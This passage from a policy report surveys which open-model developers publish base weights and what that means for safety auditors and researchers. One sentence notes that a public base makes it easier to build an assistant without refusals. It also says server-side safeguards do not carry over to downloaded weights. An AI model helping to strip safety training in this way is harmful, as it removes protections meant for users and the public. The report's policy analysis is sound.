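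Governments have mostly debated open models as a whole. According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Which developers publish base weights

Several major families of open models still include base weights, and others don't.

| Model family | Public base weights |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes, with checkpoints from every stage of training |
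| Qwen3.5 | Yes, for sizes including 9 billion and 35 billion parameters |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes, including a 284-billion-parameter base for the Flash version |
| Qwen 3 32B | No |
| gpt-oss | No |

Qwen gives the most specific reason for releasing base weights. In the model card for its 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base, it lists the intended uses as fine-tuning, experiments with examples in the prompt, and other research and development, and says the model is not for direct interaction. Qwen also says it trained the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation so that people can fine-tune the base for chat more efficiently. This helps legitimate developers, but it also makes it easier to build an assistant without refusals.

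The label "base" can be unclear even on an official page. The Qwen3.5-9B-Base model card described the checkpoint as "pre-trained only", but its overview listed both pre-training and post-training. A user who wanted to do all the post-training independently asked on the page whether the checkpoint had already had any. An auditor who assumed such a checkpoint had no safety training could misjudge what later training had changed.

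DeepSeek lists its V4 base models for download alongside the tuned models. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) dates the original Pro release to April 23, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes a later official version that replaces that preview. After such an update, anyone comparing the new tuned model with an older base needs to confirm that the model still derives from that base.

A developer can publish a finished model's weights without publishing its base. Qwen (2026) announced the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 on August 12, and the model's repository holds the post-trained version. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in October, after three more weeks of training had raised its scores in coding and cyber defense. An attacker or auditor therefore can't tell from a headline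 about "open weights" whether the base is also available.

Meta's plans show how publishing weights can change what a safety claim has to cover. Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concluded that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" had reduced catastrophic risks enough to release the model in its assistant, Meta AI. Meta declined to publish the weights at the time, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that in August Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and said it planned to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2.

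Safeguards on Meta's servers don't come with downloaded weights, so the April conclusion doesn't automatically apply to an open release. Meta would need evidence about what people could do with the weights after modifying them, and with the base weights too if it published them. Mark Zuckerberg's stated reason for openness, that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, supports publishing capable models but not specifically their bases.

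### What researchers and auditors gain

A public base mainly benefits people who want to study a model or build on it. The user who asked about the Qwen3.5 base needed a checkpoint with as little assistant training as possible, because any earlier post-training would have affected the results. Safety researchers need such a checkpoint for a similar reason. Kwon's control experiments and Zhong and Raghunathan's study of released chat models both depended on public bases.

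Base weights are more useful when the developer keeps the training data private. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without the data, an outsider can't tell directly whether a behavior came from pretraining or from later training, but can check whether the base model already has it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) shares more than most developers, and in November 2026 it began a series of releases meant to open the whole process of building AI to researchers.

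Auditors have some substitutes for a public base. For a change made late in training, the previous version of the chat model is a better reference. A developer could also share the base privately. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) says Zuckerberg's policy proposals include giving the government access to intermediate training checkpoints. Private access would let officials or approved auditors compare checkpoints without making the base available to attackers. But the developer would then help decide who could examine the model, and other researchers couldn't check the auditors' findings by repeating the comparison.
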